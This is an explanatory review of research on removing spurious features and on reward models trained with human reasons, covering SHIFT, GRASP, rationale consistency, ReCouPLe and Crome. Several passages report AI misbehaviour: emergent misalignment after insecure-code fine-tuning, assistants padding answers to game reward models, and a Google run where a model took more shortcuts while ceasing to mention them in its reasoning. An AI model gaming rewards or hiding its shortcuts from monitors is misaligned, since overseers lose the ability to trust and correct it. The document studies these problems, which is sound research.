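One person can manage 67 features, but larger models may need thousands. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses GPT-5-mini to rate 4,096 internal directions in the image model CLIP, citing their number as the reason for not inspecting them by hand. GPT-5-mini scores each direction from 1 to 5 for how strongly it relates to background or location, and the method removes those that score 3 or more.

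Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated the judgement step in SHIFT. For each feature, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the five passages where it was most active and the words it promoted, then scored how closely the feature related to each concept from 0 to 4. The researchers labelled 60 examples by hand and adjusted the prompt where their ratings differed from the model's. Agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was then 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. This is moderate agreement at best, and the figures are probably too high if the researchers measured them on the same examples they had used to adjust the prompt.

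The automated method still worked on Pythia-70M. With the best autoencoder, profession accuracy rose from 72% to 91% for professors and nurses, and from 63% to 88% for architects and journalists. A newer kind of autoencoder at a single place in the model reached 90%, compared with 88% for a set of 16 ordinary ones like those in the original study. These are best-case results, since choosing the best autoencoder requires balanced labels.

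On Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, the classifier mostly learned profession even though gender predicted the labels just as well. There was little gender bias to remove, so the researchers reversed the test and removed profession features instead, which raised gender accuracy from 64% to 83%. Training batch size also affected which cue the classifier learned.

The judge turned out to matter little for comparing autoencoders. Scores with and without its filter had a correlation of 0.81. *SAEBench* accordingly drops the judge and removes a fixed number of the features most associated with the spurious concept. It then reports how much of the possible improvement this achieves:

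score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

By this formula, the human judgements on the biographies scored (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86.

Chanin used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features to test whether the automated score tracks an autoencoder's quality. He compared 35 trained autoencoders with a perfect one that contained the true features. When the test removed ten features, the perfect autoencoder scored below 11 of the trained ones. When it removed 500, better autoencoders tended to score worse, with a correlation of −0.64 between quality and score. On a real language model, the score sometimes fell during an autoencoder's training, and Chanin advises against using it.

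One possible reason is that the automated rule removes a fixed number of features. In a perfect autoencoder, a single feature represents the spurious concept, so a rule that removes ten also removes nine others, some of which may be useful. A person would remove only that one. Chanin's results count against the automated score and the rankings based on it, but they do not directly test SHIFT with a human judge.

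### Blocking the new link and keeping the feature

Switching a feature off may remove something the model needs, as Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*. For example, a model might need its representation of malicious intent to recognise a scam, even if nobody wants it to act with malicious intent. They argue that an intervention should prevent fine-tuning from making the model newly dependent on such a feature, without changing what the model learned about it in pretraining.

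Gilligan-Lee and colleagues use emergent misalignment as their main example. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, but not when the training data presented the same code as teaching material. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues infer that the model learned both a task, writing insecure code, and a persona, someone who hides vulnerabilities on purpose, because every example in the original data contained both.

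Their method, GRASP (GRadient projection of Associated Spurious Patterns), begins with an ordinary fine-tuning run. This uses LoRA, a common technique that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction, ΔW, to each weight matrix. For each ΔW, a singular value decomposition finds the output direction u and the input direction v of its strongest component. The first run is then thrown away and the model trains again from the start. At every step, the method subtracts from each gradient g its component along that pair of directions:

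g ← g − (uᵀgv)·uvᵀ

If u = v = (1, 0) and the gradient has rows (5, 1) and (2, 3), then uᵀgv is 5 and the rows become (0, 1) and (2, 3). The top-left weight keeps its pretrained value, and the other three can change. Switching off the output direction u would instead discard everything the top row produces, including what the model learned in pretraining.

The method assumes that the strongest component is the spurious one. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues derive this from three conditions:

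- The persona pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, and only the strength of the push varies.
- The task is complex, so its average gradient, of size M, spreads roughly evenly over many directions, r in number.
- The persona is surprising to the pretrained model, so its average push, A, is much larger than M.

With enough data, the match between the directions found and the true ones (the product of their cosines) is then at least:

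1 − 2M / (A√r)

If A is five times M and the task spreads over 16 directions, the match is at least 0.9. If the task has only one direction, the guarantee falls to 0.6, and if A is also no larger than M, the formula gives −1, which guarantees nothing. The projection also removes part of the task, at most about 1/√r of its average gradient for a task with r directions, or a quarter when r is 16.

### Insecure code, medical advice and political drift

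Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested GRASP on a 32-billion-parameter coding model and, for the other two tasks, a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model. The medical data consisted of 7,049 conversations with subtly wrong advice. For political drift, they fine-tuned the model on 3,407 Reddit posts about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning, and then measured how often it leaned right on topics such as immigration and gun control.

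The experiments compared GRASP with ablation, which switches off a direction in the activations, either during fine-tuning or only when the finished model runs. The coding figures for ablation come from the version of a 2025 method, concept ablation fine-tuning, that had the least misalignment. The other ablation figures use the directions that GRASP found.

| Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | Ablation in training | Ablation in use | GRASP |
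|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code: misaligned answers | 4.0% | 0.5% | – | 0.0% |
| Code: insecure completions (the task) | 93.9% | 84.8% | – | 92.3% |
| Medical: misaligned answers | 2.7% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Medical: match to training style, 0–5 | 2.28 | 2.85 | 1.18 | 2.28 |
| Political: leaning right | 0.473 | 0.459 | 0.416 | 0.397 |
| Political: financial content, 0–5 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.99 |

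The strongest result is on insecure code. After training with GRASP, none of the model's 800 answers to general questions was misaligned, compared with 59.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, counting incoherent answers in both cases. However, the 800 answers came from only eight questions, each asked 100 times, and GRASP trained for three passes over the data while ordinary fine-tuning used two. After two passes, GRASP's task score was 86.2%, slightly below the 87.3% of another version of concept ablation, but that version left 2.4% of answers misaligned.

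GRASP did better here than a direction derived from labelled examples. With that direction blocked, misalignment was 0.6% after one pass over the data but 3.3% after two, apparently because the model learned to encode the persona differently.

The medical results fit the objection to ablation less well. Ablation in use did hurt task performance, and the model refused to answer 65 of 800 questions. But ablation during training scored higher on the task than GRASP (2.85 against 2.28), although it removed less of the misalignment. The percentages also represent few answers. Of 800 answers, 2.7% is about 22 and 0.5% is about four.

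GRASP cut the rightward drift on political topics by more than half, measured from the model's starting level of 0.336. The reported improvement in financial content is only relative to the other fine-tuned models. The model scored better before any fine-tuning (1.69), so training on the Reddit posts made it worse at the task it was supposed to learn.

None of the experiments blocked a random direction, or the second-strongest one, as a control. Such a control would be useful because Herrewijnen and colleagues found that random words often worked about as well as highlighted ones. Still, blocking the direction preserved the task score on insecure code, which suggests that the direction was not mainly about the task.

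### What people still have to decide

GRASP needs no highlights, edits or concept labels. But the singular value decomposition finds whatever the model learned most strongly in fine-tuning, whether or not anyone wanted it. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on varied customer questions, all answered in a formal style that the model seldom used before. The style is consistent, surprising and separate from a complex task, so it meets all three conditions, and GRASP would block it even if teaching that style was the purpose of the training.

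Gilligan-Lee and colleagues point out that their theorem guarantees nothing when its conditions fail, and they consider this an advantage of the method. However, the algorithm removes the strongest direction whether or not the theorem applies, so if the task is simple, it could remove the direction that represents the task itself.

A person could therefore inspect the directions and decide whether each represents a link worth removing. This is the same decision as in SHIFT, but the person would have less information. Marks and colleagues could read the passages that activated each feature and the words it promoted, and autoencoder training had favoured features that are active on few inputs. A singular vector has had no such training and may mix several concepts. A developer would probably learn more by testing the first fine-tuned model on unrelated questions, though this requires some idea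 of what might have gone wrong.

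## Human reasons in the training of reward models

Chat assistants learn much of their behaviour from a reward model. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, the reward model learns to score the preferred answers higher, and the assistant is then trained to give answers that score highly. The comparisons usually record only which answer people preferred. Some researchers now add reasons for the preference, so that the reward model can learn what made the answer better.

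### How a reward model comes to favour long answers

Most reward models give each answer a score r and turn the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training a reward model raises the probability it assigns to the choices that people made. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues point out in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) that each choice conveys at most one bit of information, so it has many possible explanations.

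Suppose an annotator always prefers the more accurate answer, which is also the longer one in 70% of pairs. A reward model that used only length would fit these choices best by scoring the longer answer 0.85 points higher, because 1/(1 + e^−0.85) is 0.70. Unless a reward model detects every factual error, giving weight to length helps it predict the choices, for the same reason that a learner with a noisy measurement of a review's wording gave weight to special effects. Headings, bullet points and a confident tone can gain weight in the same way if better answers tend to have them.

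The assistant's training can turn a modest bias into a large one. Suppose the reward model gives 2 points for a correct answer and 0.5 for every hundred words. Correcting a wrong answer earns the assistant 2 points, but so does adding 400 words of padding. Padding earns points on every question, including those the assistant can't answer, so training pushes it toward longer answers. In these padded answers, length is no longer a sign of accuracy, as it was in the human comparisons. The assistant's training therefore produces the distribution shift that makes the reward model fail, and scores can keep rising without the answers improving.

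### Comparing a judge's reasons with an expert's

A generative reward model is a language model that writes its reasons before choosing between two answers, so researchers can compare its reasons with human ones. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Alibaba's Qwen team, used this comparison to evaluate models and then to train them.

One benchmark of 1,000 comparisons draws on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts compared answers and explained their choices. GPT-5 split the experts' comments into separate points, keeping specific faults and dropping vague or conflicting remarks. General conversation, code, science and multilingual tasks each supply 250 comparisons. Each comparison has three to seven points, with an average of 4.37.

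In one comparison, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with the message that people should play in advance to relieve stress and a limit of 100. The experts preferred answer B and made four points:

- Answer A never names the product.
- It uses hashtags, which don't suit advertisements.
- It exceeds 100 characters.
- Answer B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3-mini also preferred B. Its reasons were that B labelled its advertisements as under 100 characters, used emoji and separated the versions clearly. None of these matched any of the four reasons that humans gave. o3-mini relied on B's label instead of checking the length, although an answer over the limit could carry the same label. The larger o3 also chose B and matched three of the four human reasons, missing only the one about hashtags.

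To score a model, another language model compares every human point i with every reason j that the model gave, and assigns each pair a score s_ij between 0 and 1. A program then finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total:

S = max over one-to-one matchings of Σ s_ij

Rationale consistency = average of S / (number of human points)

The one-to-one rule prevents a broad reason from counting more than once. Suppose a judge's only reason is that A ignores the instructions, and this reason scores 0.5 against both the missing name and the length limit. Counting both matches would give 1 out of 4, or 0.25. Under the rule, only one match counts, which gives 0.5 out of 4, or 0.125.

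Wang and colleagues tested 19 leading models of the time and required each to give the same number of reasons, such as five. Since humans gave about four points for most comparisons, a model that gives five reasons can usually include an irrelevant one without penalty.

### Right choices with different reasons

Accuracy and rationale consistency generally rose together, but models with similar accuracy could differ greatly in consistency. o3-mini chose the preferred answer about as often as o3, yet its consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash was similarly much less consistent than Gemini 3 Pro. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 on consistency.

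Wang and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" to mean making the right choices for the wrong reasons. In AI safety, the term usually describes a model that behaves well in training so that its developers won't change it. Here, o3-mini's reliance on a label looks more like an ordinary shortcut, and nothing in these results suggests such a plan.

The measure is fairly stable. Replacing the language model that does the matching with a stronger one barely changed the scores (R² = 0.983). The ranking of models was also similar (rank correlation of 0.85) on 207 creative-writing comparisons with reasons from different annotators.

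A score of 0.4 is harder to evaluate without knowing how well one expert's reasons match another's. When two of Kaushik and colleagues' editors revised the same film review, for example, they rarely changed the same words. A judge's reasons can be good even if they miss an expert's points.

GPT-5 may also alter the human reasons when it splits them into points. In one conversation, a user insists that Margaret Thatcher hypnotised a minister. GPT-5 listed the point that the first answer doesn't directly refute this, but none of the three experts said so in their published comments, and the answer does say that the minister was speaking metaphorically. However, Wang and colleagues inspected 93 random cases and found that the points reflected the experts' comments faithfully.

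### Rewarding the choice and the reasons together

To train a judge, Wang and colleagues multiply two scores:

R = R_outcome × R_rationale

R_outcome is 1 if the judge chooses the answer that people preferred and 0 otherwise. R_rationale is the average precision of its reasons, which depends on their order:

R_rationale = Σ_k P(k) · I(k) / (number of human points)

I(k) is 1 if the judge's kth reason matches a human point and 0 otherwise, and P(k) is the share of its first k reasons that match. With four human points, matches in first and third place give a score of (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42, while matches in fourth and fifth place give (1/4 + 2/5)/4 = 0.16.

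In the advertising example, o3-mini's judgment would receive no reward, the same as if it had chosen the wrong answer. The judgment from o3 would receive 0.75 if it listed its three matching reasons first. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge learned to list good reasons and then give verdicts inconsistent with them.

The product also gives a finer signal. The training algorithm samples several judgments of the same pair and reinforces those with above-average reward. If all of them reach the right verdict, a reward based only on the verdict is the same for each, so the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. The product still gives better-argued judgments a higher reward.

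The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks for judges with 14 billion and 30 billion parameters. RM-Bench tests whether a judge detects small errors despite differences in style, and JudgeBench contains hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Judges of the same size differed only in their training reward.

| Benchmark | 14B, verdict only | 14B, verdict and reasons | 30B, verdict only | 30B, verdict and reasons |
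|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 83.6 | 86.7 | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| JudgeBench | 70.0 | 79.1 | 75.7 | 82.0 |

The larger judge had the best results in Wang and colleagues' comparison with other reward models, though by less than a point on each benchmark. They report that both sizes gained more than 7% on JudgeBench, but the table gives 6.3 points for the larger one, or 22 of the 350 pairs. Eight of those 22 came from the 42 coding pairs, and the larger judge did not improve on mathematics in either benchmark.

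Judges trained with and without human reasons earned almost the same outcome reward during training, but those trained with human reasons did better on other benchmarks. This is what one would expect if the reasons had steered them toward features that carry over to new data.

Part of the gain could still come from the more detailed reward signal. A useful control would be to train a judge on reasons written by a language model, which would make the reward just as detailed without using human knowledge.

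### What happens to the reasons in training

Training on verdicts alone made the judge's reasons less like human ones. The next table shows rationale consistency in-domain (HelpSteer3) and out-of-domain (creative writing).

| Training | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.239 |
| Verdict only | 0.211 | 0.168 |
| Verdict and reasons | 0.372 | 0.253 |

Supervising the reasons raised consistency well above its starting level on HelpSteer3, but mostly prevented a decline on creative writing, where the score ended only 0.014 above the untrained model's. Some of the gain on HelpSteer3 may reflect what its experts tend to mention and which of their remarks GPT-5 kept.

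After training on verdicts alone, 62% of the judge's reasons praised one answer without comparing it with the other, up from 18% before training. Reasons that concerned only format, length or tone also became more common. Wang and colleagues suggest that checking evidence takes effort and barely affects a reward for the right verdict, so training favours easier cues. Supervising the reasons reduced one-sided praise to almost nothing and made 98.7% of reasons cite specific evidence. The 98.7% figure is less surprising because GPT-5 had already removed reasons without specific evidence from the human lists.

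Wang and colleagues then used the 30-billion-parameter judges to train an assistant and tested it on Arena Hard v2, where a language model grades the answers. On creative writing, the assistant scored 41.1% before this training, 62.0% after training with the verdict-only judge, and 69.1% after training with the judge trained on reasons. On hard prompts, the scores were 12.6%, 19.1% and 21.2%, and the confidence intervals of the last two overlap. Wang and colleagues attribute the larger gain on creative writing to specific demands in those prompts, such as word limits and required elements, which a judge can verify only by checking the text.

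### Whether the judge relies on its stated reasons

A judge could prefer an answer because it is longer, list the faults an expert would list, and still earn full reward. Matching human reasons therefore makes a judge's explanations more plausible but does not prove that they are faithful. Steering attention toward highlighted words had the same weakness.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning often justifies a biased decision instead of causing it. When they tried rewarding only the reasons, they confirmed that a judge's verdicts may not match its reasons.

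The reasons can influence the verdict because the judge writes them first. As with written explanations for labels, writing them also requires information about the text, such as whether an advertisement names the product, and the judge can then use that information when it chooses.

Better accuracy on RM-Bench is stronger evidence than better-matched reasons that the judge has changed what it bases its preferences on, because the benchmark includes misleading differences in style. Counterfactual edits would test this more directly. One edit would add the name "Tips" to answer A and bring it under the limit, with nothing else changed, to see whether the judge's preference moves toward A. Another would make an answer longer without making it better, to check that the preference stays the same.

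### A penalty on written reasoning at Google

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of earning reward without doing the task as intended.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, the model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often related terms appeared in its reasoning. Signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

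If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. On this estimate, the model mostly discussed its shortcuts in fewer or different words. Monitoring only those terms would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

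In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the model's reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the decline, although the affected run was small and not part of any production model. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A model can avoid a penalty on certain statements by leaving them out, without changing how it solves the task. To earn a reward for matching human reasons, however, it has to identify the faults that people found and also choose the right answer.

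But the reward for matched reasons contains a milder penalty of the same kind. Suppose that a judge's first three reasons match three of four human points, which earns 0.75. If the judge also relied on length and listed it as its first reason, the matches would move to second, third and fourth place, and the reward would fall to (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4)/4 = 0.48. Training therefore discourages the judge from mentioning length, whether or not it relies on length. Superficial reasons may have disappeared in Wang and colleagues' experiment because the judge stopped using superficial cues, or partly because it stopped reporting them.

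### ReCouPLe: scoring along the direction of a reason

Hwang and colleagues' method, ReCouPLe, uses the reason to calculate the score, so the reward model doesn't have to generate text. The model scores trajectories, which are sequences of an agent's observations and actions. They tested the method only on simulated robots.

Suppose a robot must pick up the larger of two cubes, and the larger cube is red in every training comparison. A reward model can predict every training preference from colour alone, and then favour a small red cube over a large blue one. Adding the reason "the cube is larger" to the training data could help the model learn to use size instead.

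An existing language model converts the task description into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ, and its weights stay fixed. The part of the system that learns is an encoder, which turns each trajectory into a vector φ. The reward is the inner product φ · θ. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part along the direction of the reason and a remainder:

φ_reason = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

φ_rest = φ − φ_reason

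Each part gives its own reward when multiplied by θ. Training requires the first reward to predict the preference by itself. The strict version of ReCouPLe also penalises the squared difference between the two trajectories' remaining rewards. Another term limits the reason's share of the total reward, so that the encoder doesn't put everything along the reason's direction.

For example, let ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (0.8, 0.6), and suppose the second number in φ represents colour. The preferred trajectory has φ = (1, 3) and the other has φ = (1, 1), so their total rewards are 2.6 and 1.4. Ordinary training would give this a fairly low loss, since the right choice has a probability of 0.77. In ReCouPLe, the reward along the reason is 0.8 for both trajectories, so the right choice has a probability of only 0.5. The remaining rewards differ by 1.2, which adds a penalty of 1.2² = 1.44. The encoder can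 lower both losses only by making the trajectories differ along the reason's direction.

The projection alone does not ensure that this direction represents size. In a single task where the larger cube is always red, the encoder could represent colour there instead and satisfy the losses equally well. Using the same reason in several tasks makes this harder. In Hwang and colleagues' tests, the larger cube was red when the task was to pick or pull it and blue when the task was to place or push it. A direction that represented only redness would therefore give the wrong preference in some tasks, while one that represented size would work in all of them.

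The table shows how often the reward model chose correctly from images after the researchers swapped the colours. One baseline learned from preferences alone. The other also learned that the preferred trajectory should score higher along the reason's direction, but did not split the reward. The looser version of ReCouPLe lets the remaining rewards differ, as long as the difference along the reason's direction is larger.

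| Method | Pick, trained on two tasks | Push, trained on two tasks | Average, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 16.7 | 67.3 | 70.5 |
| Preferences and reasons, no split | 29.0 | 81.3 | 88.9 |
| ReCouPLe, strict | 70.7 | 98.7 | 98.5 |
| ReCouPLe, looser | 43.3 | 92.7 | 98.5 |

On the picking task, the reward model scored far below the 50% expected from guessing when it was trained without reasons, so it must have relied on colour. Reasons helped, but splitting the reward helped considerably more. Even without reasons, more varied tasks raised accuracy on picking from 16.7% to 53.3%.

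The advantage was much smaller when the reward model received numerical descriptions of the scene instead of images. With four tasks, the strict version averaged 87.8% after the colour swap, compared with 86.4% for preferences alone. When Hwang and colleagues removed the requirement on the remaining rewards, the average fell to 74.5%. That requirement seems to matter at least as much as the reason's direction.

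In another test, the background colour predicted the preference and the reasons varied from pair to pair. After the colours changed, the looser version was right 79.3% of the time on pushing a cube and 90.0% on pushing it around a wall, compared with 36.7% and 22.7% for training on preferences alone. The looser version suits such data better because trajectories often differ in legitimate ways that the stated reason doesn't mention. ReCouPLe also carried over somewhat to a task it wasn't trained on, where the strict version reached 66.3% and training on preferences alone reached 54.7%.

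The strict version did not need a reason for every pair. It was right 78.3% of the time on the colour-swapped picking task when only a quarter of the pairs had reasons, compared with 82.0% when all of them did. Using 16 different phrasings of the reason raised accuracy to 86.7%.

ReCouPLe is designed to rely on the causal judgement of the person who gives the preference, but in these experiments a program supplied the reasons. For the cubes, it attached "the cube is larger" to every pair. For the other tasks, it drew reasons from the components of the simulator's true reward, favouring those on which the preferred trajectory did best. The reasons were therefore much more reliable than human ones would be.

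The method may also be harder to apply to written answers, because a language model probably represents "the answer is more thorough" and "the answer is longer" with similar vectors. Projecting onto one would then keep much of the other.

### Causal rubrics: altered answers and ties

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) introduces Crome, a method in which a language model, rather than people, makes the causal judgement. Gemini 2.0 Flash first names the attributes that should determine the quality of an answer to a given question, such as factual accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites answers to be better or worse in one of these attributes, while trying to leave everything else unchanged. The reward model learns to prefer the better version of each pair, much as classifiers learned from human counterfactual edits.

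These pairs alone could strengthen a spurious feature, because a rewrite that makes an answer clearer may also make it longer. Crome therefore also shows the reward model pairs of answers together with an unrelated question. Neither answer is any use for that question, so they count as a tie, and any difference in score must come from something other than how well they answer it. If Δ is the difference in score, the loss for a tie is:

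−½ [ln σ(Δ) + ln σ(−Δ)], where σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−Δ)

The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal. If the reward model scores the longer answer 2 points higher, the loss rises to 1.13. Nobody has to identify length as a problem beforehand.

A reward model trained to score two answers equally when they are paired with an unrelated question could learn to check relevance first. It could then give irrelevant answers equal scores and still prefer longer answers among relevant ones. A variant of Crome avoids this by keeping the original question. It rewrites the worse answer to match the better one's content but keeps the worse one's style, then labels the two a tie. This variant did best on reWordBench, which changes prompts and answers in ways that shouldn't affect the ranking. Ties on unrelated questions did best on RewardBench, a standard test with unaltered answers.

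The next table shows accuracy on RewardBench for reward models built from Gemma-2-9B that compare two answers directly. RRM is an earlier method that adds comparisons with answers to other questions.

| Training | Overall | Safety | Reasoning | Hard chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 81.2 | 77.5 | 85.9 | 63.6 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 74.7 | 87.3 | 71.1 |
| Crome | 87.8 | 87.1 | 94.4 | 72.3 |

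Most of the improvement was in safety and reasoning. The gains varied by model. With Qwen2.5-7B, the overall score was only 1.1 points higher than RRM's, and the hard chat score was 3.1 points lower.

On reWordBench, Crome did better than the other methods on 21 of 23 kinds of change to the text, including paraphrases and irrelevant additions. Its advantage in robustness is smaller when measured by the drop in accuracy from RewardBench, which was 19.8% for Crome and 21.5% for RRM. Much of Crome's lead on altered text therefore reflects better accuracy in general.

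Another test of exploitation had a language model write N answers to each prompt and the reward model pick the one it scored highest. A larger N gives the reward model more chances to pick an answer that scores high for a bad reason. GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice to the ordinary reward model's in 28% of cases with N = 4 and 45% with N = 32. It preferred the ordinary model's choice in 14% and 22%, and the rest were ties. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice about 67% of the time at both values of N, so Crome's advantage did not grow with more candidates. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, however, its lead over the other reward models did increase with N. In these tests, the reward models only chose among finished answers. An assistant trained on their scores would have more opportunity to exploit them.

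Crome's theoretical analysis offers a reason why the method might work without a list of spurious features. In a simplified model with m altered pairs, k causal attributes and ℓ spurious ones, the error depends on ℓ only through a factor of roughly:

√( log(k + ℓ) / m )

With few causal attributes, increasing the number of spurious ones from a thousand to a million raises this factor by only about 40%. But the analysis assumes that changing a causal attribute doesn't affect any spurious ones. This assumption often fails, as when a clearer answer is also longer, which is why the ties on unrelated questions are useful.

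Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench fell from 5.3 points to 2.6 when Gemma-3-27B named the attributes and wrote the rewrites instead of Gemini. The study interprets the remaining gain as a sign that the method's strength does not come only from what the model writing the examples knows, though the smaller gain suggests that this knowledge matters too.

Crome is limited by how well the language model identifies what makes an answer good. If that model lists a confident tone as one of the attributes of a good answer, its improved versions will sound more confident, and the reward model will learn to treat tone as causal. Wang and colleagues' results give some grounds for concern, because even the strongest judges in their evaluation recovered less than half of the experts' points. People could correct some of these mistakes by reviewing the attributes before the language model writes any examples,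 which would take much less work than explaining every preference.
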